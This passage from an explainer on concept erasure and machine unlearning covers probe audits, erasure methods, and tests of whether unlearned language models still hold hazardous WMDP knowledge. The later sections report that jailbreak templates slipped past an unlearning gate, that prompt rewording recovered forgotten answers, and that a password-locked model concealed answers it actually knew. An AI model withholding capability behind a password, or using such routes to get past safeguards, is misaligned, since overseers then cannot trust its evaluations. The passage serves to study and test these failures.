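If a release reveals nothing beyond W, no attacker can score above the ceiling, so a higher score shows conditional leakage. A score below the ceiling does not rule out leakage, because the eraser may only have made it hard to compare patients with different diagnoses, while patients with the same diagnosis remain easy to tell apart.

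Most of the leak required a nonlinear attacker, since a logistic regression that knew the diagnosis reached only 0.606. Part of this linear leakage came from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and applying it to another. He and colleagues removed this source of error by fitting LEACE on the embeddings they released. A logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one, which fits the theorem's prediction that some linear leakage must remain.

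The exact size of the main leak is uncertain. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, and comparisons involving them carry about half the weight in the combined score. The data also come from one hospital and cover one pair of labels. Two other networks scored lower, at 0.671 and 0.648, but still above the threshold. These results make a good case that the leak is real, but they don't show that 0.771 is typical.

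### Erasing only what the diagnosis does not reveal

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that gives up guardedness over all patients to get it within each diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) estimates the covariance between the embedding and Z separately for each diagnosis. After the same whitening step as ordinary LEACE, it removes up to two directions, given by c₀ and c₁. It is not designed to remove the last term of the equation, which comes from the association between the diagnosis and the tube.

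The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the eraser without either label because every embedding goes through the same formula.

The table gives AUROCs for the RAD-DINO embeddings. Better erasure means lower AUROCs for attackers who know the diagnosis and higher AUROCs for the collapsed-lung detectors.

| Task | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
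| Detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear detector lost under LEACE, and the best attacker who knew the diagnosis did about equally well against both methods. The neural network lost little accuracy under LEACE, so a team that trains one would gain much less from switching to TC-LEACE.

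As the worked example suggests, LEACE did most of its damage to comparisons between X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a tube and X-rays with neither. The linear detector ranked the X-ray with both higher 95% of the time with unedited embeddings, 61% after LEACE, and 89% after TC-LEACE. Some of the original accuracy probably came from the detector recognising the tube itself. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on X-rays without tubes, so preserving that shortcut doesn't fully explain its advantage.

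A standard audit would rank the two erasers in the wrong order. An attacker who doesn't have the diagnosis does better against TC-LEACE than against the other eraser, but only because the attacker can still infer the diagnosis, and what it implies, from the edited embeddings. TC-LEACE is unsuitable if the hospital wants to prevent that inference too.

After TC-LEACE, a neural network can still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of W and Z, and here it had only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. This shortage probably explains why the logistic regression did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE. With the two other networks, the best attacker's score was 0.025 and 0.023 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, a small increase but more than chance would readily explain.

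### Results for 85 pairs of attributes

To see how the strength of the association matters, He and colleagues ran the same comparison on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, using four general-purpose image networks. In one pair, W was smiling and Z was high cheekbones. They chose the pairs and hypotheses in advance and set aside 80% of the people for the main experiment.

After LEACE, neural network attackers without access to W had an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the network, compared with the 0.538 to 0.554 already reported for linear probes. Attackers given W had an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 among people with the same value of W. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, measured as AUROC above 0.5.

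These figures are mainly evidence that linear erasure fails against nonlinear readers. A neural network without W would have revealed the problem just as well, since its score differed from the conditional score by only 0.003 on average. W and Z were weakly associated in most pairs, and the difference was larger where the association was stronger. Side information mattered more for linear attackers. With the network CLIP, a logistic regression given W reached 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

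One hypothesis about TC-LEACE failed. He and colleagues had predicted that, over all 85 pairs, it would reduce the part of the linear detector's loss that comes from comparing people with different values of Z. The loss fell for all four networks, but after correction for the study's twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold.

In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the least associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. TC-LEACE therefore looks worthwhile only when the association is strong. The X-ray results fit this narrower claim, but the study did not formally test it on the CelebA pairs.

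The researchers also found that an engineer can estimate, before applying LEACE, how much it will reduce a linear detector's performance. Their formula needs only the strength of the association and the detector's accuracy on unedited embeddings within each group of Z. On CelebA, its predictions were off by about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

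### Running a conditional audit

An engineer should first ask which labels a reader might know, be allowed to infer or find elsewhere. For a chest X-ray, these could include the diagnosis, the patient's age and the hospital ward. An audit that uses only the diagnosis covers only a reader who knows the diagnosis. Choosing a single W without checking the others would assume that the data holder knows what outsiders know, a mistake that k-anonymity also invites.

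For each choice of W, the audit has five steps:

1. Count the people with each combination of W and Z, and calculate the imputation ceiling.
2. Train attackers on edited embeddings together with W, using people whose data did not go into the eraser.
3. Test the attackers on new people, and calculate the AUROC separately for each value of W.
4. Shuffle Z among people with the same W in the attackers' training data, retrain, and repeat to find out how high a score can get by luck.
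5. Run the same attackers on the unedited embeddings, to see how much the edit helped.

The attackers should include a neural network, which can use the embeddings differently depending on W. A single linear predictor with W as an extra input applies the same weights to the embedding whatever the value of W. In the coin-flip example, it would find nothing, because the release must be read one way when W is 0 and the opposite way when W is 1. Training a separate linear attacker for each value of W would also solve this.

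If W has many values or combines several labels, some groups will be too small to score separately. The engineer can then follow *Conditional probing* and compare the cross-entropy of a probe given only W with that of a probe given both W and the embedding. The engineer should still report how many people had rare combinations, because a good average can hide a leak that affects only them.

A score clearly above the shuffled results means that the embeddings reveal something about Z that W does not. The engineer should check this for each value of W, since an average can hide exposure in one group. If a group contains only a handful of people with Z, the audit provides little evidence about that group, and the report should give the count instead of treating a score near 0.5 as a pass.

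If the ceiling is close to 1, a reader who knows W can already infer Z for almost everyone, so even a perfect conditional result will not keep Z secret, and the hospital has to decide whether it can release W at all. If the ceiling is acceptable and every well-populated group scores no higher than the shuffled data, the engineer can report that the tested attackers found no leakage given W. A stronger attacker, or one who knows a different label, might still find some.

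## Testing and erasing against nonlinear readers

Neural networks could still detect the concept after LEACE in both the celebrity photographs and the chest X-rays. An engineer who has to stop nonlinear readers therefore needs a stronger eraser and a way to test whether it worked. This section covers testing first because most of the evidence for stronger erasers is probe scores.

Testing against linear readers is fairly simple, because training a logistic regression reliably finds the best one for the data. No method reliably finds the best of all nonlinear readers, so the engineer has to try several kinds and train each one thoroughly to check for leaks.

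### A test with fresh probes

1. Divide the people into four groups: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probes, one to choose between them, and one for the final score. Keep all the records of one person in the same group, or a probe may score well just by recognising the person.
2. Train new probes of several kinds on the edited embeddings, each from several random starting points.
3. Train the same probes on the unedited embeddings. If a probe cannot find the concept there, its failure after the edit means nothing.
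4. Choose the best probe on the third group and score it once on the fourth. Picking the highest of many final scores would exaggerate the leak.
5. Shuffle the concept labels among the people used to train and choose the probes, and repeat steps 2 and 4 at least 19 times. If there is no leak, the real score has only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 shuffled scores.

The probes must be new because an eraser can learn to defeat one adversary without removing the concept. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained one network to encode text while a second, the adversary, tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the encoding. The first network learned to reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished encodings could still recover the attributes.

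Using several kinds of probe matters too. Simai and colleagues used three kinds to attack embeddings from their own eraser, an autoencoder described below. The table gives each probe's percentage accuracy on the biographies and on two collections of tweets labelled by dialect, a rough proxy for race.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, first tweets | Dialect, second tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
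| Guessing the majority | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the first tweets, the neural network did less than 3 points better than guessing. The nearest-neighbours probe, which predicts the most common label among the closest training points, did 7 points better.

The size of the neural network used as a probe can also change the result. Simai and colleagues used five hidden layers for their main tests because much earlier work relied on a single layer of 100 units, which can miss leakage and make an eraser look better than it is. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same probes.

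Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If 7% of patients have a chest tube, a probe that always predicts "no tube" is right 93% of the time. Another probe could give some patients a 40% chance of a tube and others almost none, and its accuracy would still be 93% because every chance is below 50%. AUROC or a balanced test set would reveal the difference.

### What a score can show

Suppose a probe gets 52% right on 2,000 people, half of whom have the concept. The 95% margin of error is

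1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The true accuracy could be anywhere from about 49.8% to 54.2%, so this result does not show leakage. With 10,000 people the margin would be about 1 point, and the same 52% would be good evidence of a small leak.

A high score, by contrast, proves that the information is there. Fano's inequality makes this exact. For a concept with two equally common values and a probe that is wrong a fraction e of the time,

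I(X;Z) ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

At 95% accuracy, h(0.05) is about 0.29, so the embeddings contain at least 0.71 bits about the concept, out of a possible 1. If the score comes from 2,000 people, the low end of the margin of error is 94%, which still implies 0.67 bits. This holds however the probe works, and a better probe could only raise the figure.

A low score does not prove that the embeddings contain little information about the concept. They would contain at most 0.084 bits about it if no predictor could exceed 54.2% accuracy, but the engineer knows only that the tested probes did not exceed it.

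Suppose an embedding consists of 100 random signs, each +1 or −1, and a concept equals the product of 30 of them. The embedding determines the concept completely, yet any 29 of those 30 signs reveal nothing about it. Ordinary neural networks would probably predict the concept no better than chance. An attacker who suspected that the concept was a product of signs could find the right 30 from a little over a hundred labelled people, by writing one equation per person and solving the equations together.

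Simai and colleagues found a milder case in a real language model. They tested MiMiC, an edit that shifts and stretches a model's activations, here to steer it away from toxic text. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it, about the same as predicting toxicity from the text's topic alone (71.4%). But anyone who knows the formula can reverse the edit, and the probes scored 84.9% once it was reversed. A reversible edit removes no information, so the drop to 71.3% showed only that the information had become harder for those probes to use. Engineers should therefore assume that attackers have the eraser's formula, and test what they could do with it.

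### Kernel erasure

Early nonlinear erasers extended the linear ones with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. A kernel works as if it computed a longer list of features for each point and then compared the lists. For a point with coordinates a and b, one common kernel uses the features a, b, a², b² and ab, apart from constant factors. Kernel erasure removes the concept linearly from these features, so no weighted sum of them can predict it.

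In the three-coordinate example, LEACE leaves s and zs. Their product equals z and is one of the kernel's features, so kernel erasure removes it. But s and zs are also among those features, so an attacker who gets the remaining features can multiply s by zs and recover z.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports a similar failure with gender. Its method worked reasonably well against attackers who used the same kernel as the eraser, but other nonlinear attackers still recovered gender. Changing the kernel, or even its settings, changes the features, so a concept missing from one set of features can still be easy to find in another.

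Akbari and colleagues point out that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately jointly Gaussian. Zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables but not in general, so kernel erasure guarantees protection only against predictors that are linear in that kernel's features.

### Density matching

Density matching is meant to make the whole distribution of embeddings, not just the average, the same for men and women. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of women, plus the average similarity between pairs of men, minus twice the average similarity between a woman and a man. With their kernel, the MMD over the whole population is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

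Their method, LEOPARD, works best in this order:

1. Remove the linear signal with a version of LEACE.
2. Choose how many dimensions to keep, and train a projection onto that many dimensions to make MMD as small as possible.
3. Replace the trained matrix with the nearest exact projection, since training satisfies that requirement only approximately.

The table shows the results on the biographies, in percent. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods that train a network to edit the embeddings.

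| Embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Ignoring the embedding | 53.5 | 33.5 |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD leaked less than the earlier methods and kept more information about profession. The test set has about 100,000 biographies, so the margin of error is only 0.3 points and 55.9% is clearly above 53.5%, which means LEOPARD still leaked something. Keeping 50 dimensions removed most of the remaining leak but lowered profession accuracy by another 11 points.

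The ranking also depends on the measure. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report description length, which estimates how hard the concept is for a probe to learn. By that measure, FaRM erased gender better than LEOPARD, even though a fully trained probe predicted gender more accurately after FaRM.

A projection can only delete directions, so erasing a concept that is spread over many of them also removes other information. On tweets, LEOPARD had to project down to 15 dimensions, and a probe still predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for both FaRM and KRaM. LEOPARD also preserved less information about whether a tweet was happy or sad. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge this limit and suggest combining density matching with nonlinear edits.

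### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Linear guardedness requires each coordinate of the representation to have zero covariance with the concept. Independence requires zero covariance for every function of the coordinates, including products such as s × zs. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) sums the squared covariances between a large family of smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the label are independent.

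To estimate HSIC for n people, a program fills in two n-by-n tables. One shows how similar the embeddings are for each pair of people, and the other shows whether the pair share a label. The program centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies matching entries, and averages the results. The estimate is large when people who share a label tend to have similar embeddings.

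Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC with the original embeddings high. If the engineer has labels for a task such as predicting professions, the network also tries to keep the HSIC with those high.
2. Recombine the output into features that are strongly related to the useful information but have zero covariance with the concept, and pass them to the next round.

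The researchers erase gradually because they expect one large step to destroy more of the useful information. Gradual erasure also lets them measure how much useful information is lost with each further reduction in leakage. In their main comparisons, the earlier methods' best results were still 8 to 14 points above guessing, depending on the dataset and setup, while Obliviator came close to guessing on all three datasets.

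The accuracy lost to erasure depended on the language model as well as on the concept. With DeepSeek embeddings and access to the profession labels, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. The loss was greater with BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and profession, and not only how the two are related in the world.

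The association between dialect and sentiment in the data also matters. In one test, the researchers made 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English, and erasing dialect then removed more information about sentiment. They attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which made HSIC harder to estimate. But part of the loss was unavoidable, because no representation independent of dialect can fully reveal a sentiment associated with dialect.

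### Keeping everything except the concept

In the autoencoder that Simai and colleagues designed, an encoder turns an embedding X into a representation R, and a decoder is trained to rebuild X from R and the true label Z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between R and Z. Because the decoder is given the label, R doesn't need to contain it, but R does need to contain everything else about X. After training, the engineer releases only R.

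Simai and colleagues prove what this would achieve if it worked perfectly. Suppose R is independent of Z, and the decoder rebuilds X exactly. Since the encoder computes R from X alone,

I(R;X) = I(R;Z) + I(R;X|Z) = 0 + H(X|Z) − H(X|R,Z) = H(X|Z).

The first term is zero because R is independent of Z, and H(X|R,Z) is zero because R and Z together determine X. R therefore keeps H(X|Z) bits of information about X. No representation independent of Z can keep more, because H(X|R,Z) cannot be negative.

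In the three-coordinate example, X = (z, s, zs) takes four equally likely values, so it contains two bits. Once z is known, only s is uncertain, so H(X|Z) is one bit, which is the most any perfect eraser could keep. Releasing s alone reaches this limit, since s is independent of z and anyone who has both s and z can rebuild all three coordinates. LEACE keeps two bits, one more than the limit.

Releasing zs alone would also satisfy the theorem, but zs is independent of s and therefore useless for predicting it. Because the theorem concerns only the number of bits that survive, an engineer can't use it to determine whether those bits are useful.

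In measurements by Simai and colleagues, the autoencoder kept more useful information than Obliviator. The table compares the two methods' profession accuracy at about the same level of gender leakage. The range for Obliviator covers versions without and with access to the profession labels, which the autoencoder did not use.

| Source of embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
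|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

One reason may be that Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove information and to preserve it. Multiplying every coordinate by ten changes HSIC but not the information, so a high HSIC with the original embeddings does not ensure that much information survives.

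These figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods, because Simai and colleagues trained each version five times and reported the run with the best balance of erasure and usefulness. The LLaMA result is also far from complete erasure, since guessing gives 53.7%.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly by computing HSIC on new tweets and comparing it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of each size, with a threshold that independent data would exceed about one time in 20. The table shows how many samples exceeded the threshold.

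| Embeddings | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, both collections | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, first collection | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Autoencoder, second collection | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With only 1,000 tweets, the edited embeddings would have appeared independent. The larger samples show a weak dependence that remained after erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 in one collection and 67 in the other. The theorem's conditions therefore did not hold for these embeddings.

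### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already proved the same upper limit of H(X|Z) bits. It also gives limits, taken from earlier privacy research, for edits that are allowed to leak some information. An edit that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X|Z) bits about the concept, and the best such edit leaks at most u × I(X;Z)/H(X) bits. In the three-coordinate example, keeping 1.5 bits requires leaking at least 0.5 bits, and the best edit leaks at most 0.75. LEACE keeps both bits, so it must leak one bit about the concept.

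The paper assumes that representations take a finite number of values and that no value occurs for both genders. Under these assumptions, an eraser that always gives the same output for the same input can reach the limit only if both genders have the same number of possible values, with the same set of probabilities. The eraser can then pair each value for women with an equally common value for men and release one symbol for both. Simai and colleagues make an equivalent assumption, that an embedding combines the concept with other content that is independent of it.

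*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the limit is out of reach when the distributions do not match, which is too pessimistic if the eraser may use randomness. Suppose women have two equally common values, while men have one value 90% of the time and another 10%. An eraser that uses no randomness would have to give everyone the same output, which keeps no information. The following random eraser does much better.

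| Original value | Share of that gender | Released symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 50% | always A |
| Woman 2 | 50% | B with probability 4/5, otherwise C |
| Man 1 | 90% | A with probability 5/9, otherwise B |
| Man 2 | 10% | always C |

Both genders now produce A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, so the symbol carries no information about gender. Anyone who also knows the gender can work out the original value. If men and women are equally common, the release keeps about 0.73 bits, which equals H(X|Z).

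Building such an eraser requires the true probability of every value. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data with known distributions, the method erased the concept completely and reached the limit when the distributions matched. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. The method still leaked less than the alternatives and kept about as much information as other nonlinear methods, but using estimated distributions doesn't guarantee independence.

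Another difficulty is that in real data almost every person has a unique embedding. An eraser could pair each woman in a file with an arbitrary man and give both the same code. The codes would then be independent of gender and keep H(X|Z) bits, but one code might stand for both a female surgeon and a male plumber, so the codes would be useless for predicting professions. The eraser would also have no rule for coding new people.

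### Is general erasure intractable?

*LEACE* conjectures that general nonlinear erasure is intractable without heavy damage unless the engineer knows how the data arose. Belrose and colleagues base this on their suspicion that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, which can be infeasible. If an embedding contains an encrypted copy of Z, an engineer without the key can't tell which part to remove. Deleting everything that might be the copy would also delete useful content.

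An engineer who knows the data were generated with the third coordinate as the product of z and s can delete the first and third coordinates and keep s. An engineer who sees only the numbers would find that the third coordinate is uncorrelated with z and might leave it in. Belrose and colleagues suggest that if a known algorithm generates the data, an engineer can remove the concept by breaking the steps that connect it to the representation.

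An encrypted copy of the concept would leak it to anyone who has the key or later obtains it. A guarantee about information therefore has to count that copy, even though most readers couldn't decode it and no practical probe would find it.

The later methods do not refute the conjecture. Obliviator, LEOPARD and the autoencoder come with no proof that their actual output is independent of the concept, and the tests on 5,000 tweets still found dependence. The perfect eraser in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* works only if the distribution of the data is known, a condition close to the exception that Belrose and colleagues allow.

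These methods give reason to doubt that real embeddings are near the worst case. At its main setting, the autoencoder lowered gender accuracy on BERT embeddings from 99.4% to 54.7%, one point above guessing, while profession accuracy fell from about 80% to 72.3%. If the embeddings had hidden gender as thoroughly as encryption would, the original 99.4% accuracy would have been impossible. The probes might still have missed a second, better hidden copy of the gender information, but an engineer can reasonably expect to stop ordinary neural networks from recovering a concept with only a moderate loss of other useful information.

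### Telling a theorem from a score

Papers on nonlinear erasure often contain both a theorem about independence and a table of probe scores. The theorem applies to the embeddings in the table only if its conditions hold for them, so a reader should find those conditions and check the evidence that they hold.

With LEACE, an engineer can compute the class means and make them exactly equal on the fitting data. The autoencoder's theorem, by contrast, assumes that R is independent of Z, and Simai and colleagues state that training is not guaranteed to achieve this. Similarly, a value of zero for MMD or HSIC over the whole population would prove independence, but training only lowers an estimate from a sample, and a small estimate is not proof.

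A claim of independence for an actual release must rest on knowledge of how the data or the release was produced. If a hospital generated s by flipping a coin unrelated to its patients, it can prove that s alone reveals nothing about them. No set of probes could establish this for 768 numbers from a neural network.

Researchers who report a probe's score should also report which probes they tried, how many people they tested them on and the margin of error. Suppose the best of five kinds of probe predicts gender with 54.7% accuracy on 20,000 new people, compared with 53.7% for guessing. The 1-point difference is larger than the 0.7-point margin of error, so the researchers should report that a small leak remains. If the probe had scored 54.0%, they could report that these probes found no leak, but not that the embeddings contain no information about gender.

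## Testing whether an unlearned model still holds hazardous knowledge

"This text is about virology" is a label like gender or "has a chest tube", because it is true or false of each input. An engineer can fit LEACE on texts about virology and texts about other subjects, then edit a language model's activations so that no linear predictor can tell the two groups apart, but this does not remove what the model knows about viruses.

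Suppose the activation for a yes-or-no question has two coordinates, t and a. The coordinate t is +1 if the question is about virology and −1 otherwise, and a is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. If yes is correct equally often for virology questions and other questions, the mean activations of the two groups differ only in t. LEACE therefore sets t to zero and leaves a unchanged, so the edited activations still contain the answer to every virology question.

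Linear guardedness is defined for one label over one collection of texts. If the label marks whether a text is about virology, and every text in the collection is, then the label never varies and guardedness holds trivially, even though the answers to the virology questions still differ from one question to the next.

A definition for facts has to start from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

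I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not differ predictably. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. No one can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so developers must rely on tests.

### What a low WMDP score establishes

Several methods lower WMDP scores by changing a model's activations. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues proposed along with the benchmark. RMU fine-tunes a model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction while keeping its activations on ordinary text roughly the same.

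GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged. It sorts the documents to be forgotten into clusters and stores the model's average activation for each cluster. A small separate model then measures how similar each incoming prompt is to each cluster. If no cluster is similar enough, the original model processes the prompt as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT rotates the activations at one layer away from the stored direction.

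GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, where guessing scores 25%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. With RMU, the model scored 28.20% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU.

GUARD-IT did slightly better than RMU by these scores, yet it removed nothing from the model. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content stays in the parameters, and that anyone with the weights can recover the original model by leaving out the edit. They intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. Even then, it works only if the gate detects the topic, because any question the gate misses goes to the unmodified model. In a test on invented authors, the gate caught 86% of the questions it was meant to catch, but only 74% after the researchers wrapped them in common jailbreak templates (prompts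 designed to get around a model's restrictions).

Near-chance scores also don't show that an engineer has found where the model stores its hazardous knowledge. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Zephyr-7B in four ways, each of which changed its activations on hazardous text along a single direction. Two used a random direction, and two used a "truth direction", which separates true answers from false ones on a general quiz. The WMDP scores are averages across biology and cybersecurity.

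| Edit | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Push towards a random direction | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Push towards the truth direction | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| Project out a random direction | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Project out the truth direction | 32.9% | 52.0% |

Neither direction is specific to pathogens or hacking, but pushing activations far enough along either one brought the score close to chance, probably by drowning out signals that later layers need. Projecting out the truth direction also lowered the score a lot, perhaps because a model needs something like it to pick the correct option on any subject. Dang and colleagues accept that their edits may be "superficial masking".

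A low score after such an edit therefore shows only that the model rarely picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions. A company that offers the model only through its own website still has to test whether it gives the hazardous information when asked in other ways.

### Can prompts bring the answers back?

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested this by changing only the prompt. To find the words in each question that mattered most to the original model, they deleted one word at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. After unlearning, models that got a question wrong had usually stopped relying on those words. The researchers then added a short instruction to the question, drawing attention to some of the important words, and tried different selections.

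The table shows the percentage of apparently forgotten answers that came back, averaged over six unlearning methods. For comparison, the researchers randomly sampled several answers to the unchanged question.

| Material | Several random answers | Emphasising important words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

The WMDP figure is the hardest to interpret because a model guessing at random among four options would answer at least one of three versions of a question correctly 58% of the time. To separate recovered knowledge from lucky guesses, a tester would have to give the same number of tries to a model that never knew the answers. The news and book questions aren't multiple choice, so guessing explains much less of those results.

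The attacker in this experiment also got the important words from the model before unlearning, an advantage most users lack. Someone who can only query a closed model would have to choose the words by judgement. But an attacker could realistically have this advantage with an open model whose earlier version is still in circulation.

Stronger unlearning was not a good solution. When Zhang and colleagues trained for slightly longer than earlier work recommends, some models began to produce nonsense regardless of the prompt. RMU was less prone to this, but the researchers had trouble lowering its recovery rate further.

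### Two readings of the hidden states

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also read its activations, often called hidden states. Linear probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, but Deeb and Roger point out that people have still jailbroken those models. The knowledge must therefore survive in a form the probes miss. Two papers from September 2026 tried other ways of reading it and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

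Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model's hidden states can contain information that its output doesn't reveal. In its last step, a language model computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a direction in the final hidden state raises all the scores equally, whatever the model stores along that direction has no effect on its answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about noise, that the hidden state can contain any amount of information about a secret while the output reveals none of it.

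The theorem shows only that this can happen. To look for it in practice, the researchers trained a new last step, or decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each decoder to produce answers from the hidden states using 80% of the questions, then tested it on the other 20%. One example concerns the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28 all produced the correct year, 2005.

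Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote WMDP's biology questions to require written answers, which another language model graded. After three of the four unlearning methods, Zephyr-7B's own answers scored close to zero, but the decoders recovered a substantial amount of the material. RMU reduced accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions the most, to 31.2%, compared with more than 41% for two of the other methods, but the decoders recovered more after RMU than after those two.

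*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a much simpler reader, which takes the hidden state at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. It averages the difference between the hidden states for the correct and wrong options over questions whose answers the model has learned, which gives a single direction. For a new question, the reader picks the option furthest along that direction as the answer the model has learned. The table shows how often this was the correct option on WMDP questions, before and after unlearning. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as rejected ones.

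| Model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 91% | 51% |

The reader was right 35% of the time on questions that Gemma and Qwen had never been able to answer, so unlearning brought both models to about that level. But the reader found the concealed answer 93% of the time in a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly unless the user gave a password.

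The two papers define successful erasure differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and does not dispute that fine-tuning may restore it. Reisizadeh and colleagues count it as a leak whenever a decoder can recover an answer from the hidden states.

Their probes also differ in power. Dingeto's uses one direction, while a decoder for Zephyr-7B has more than 100 million trainable parameters. RMU may disturb the hidden states enough to defeat the single direction but not the decoder, which would explain why it looks like the more thorough method in one paper and the leakier one in the other.

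A powerful decoder needs a careful control, however, because some of the apparent leak could come from the decoder learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the decoder's score with the unlearned model's own output rather than with a decoder trained on a model that never had the knowledge. Dingeto's comparison with unknown questions is a better control, but a fall to that level doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, the reader's accuracy on biology also fell, from 91% to 68%, so unlearning can disturb the signal in subjects it did not target.

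The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest about Zephyr-7B, the only model both tested with WMDP. Dingeto describes the fall to 51% after NPO as only partial, and the lower end of the margin of error on that figure is 44%, which is above the level for unknown questions on any of the other models tested. On balance, the evidence suggests that at least some of the knowledge remains in Zephyr's hidden states. Running both readers on the same unlearned models, and on a model that never had the knowledge, would show how much remains.

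### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

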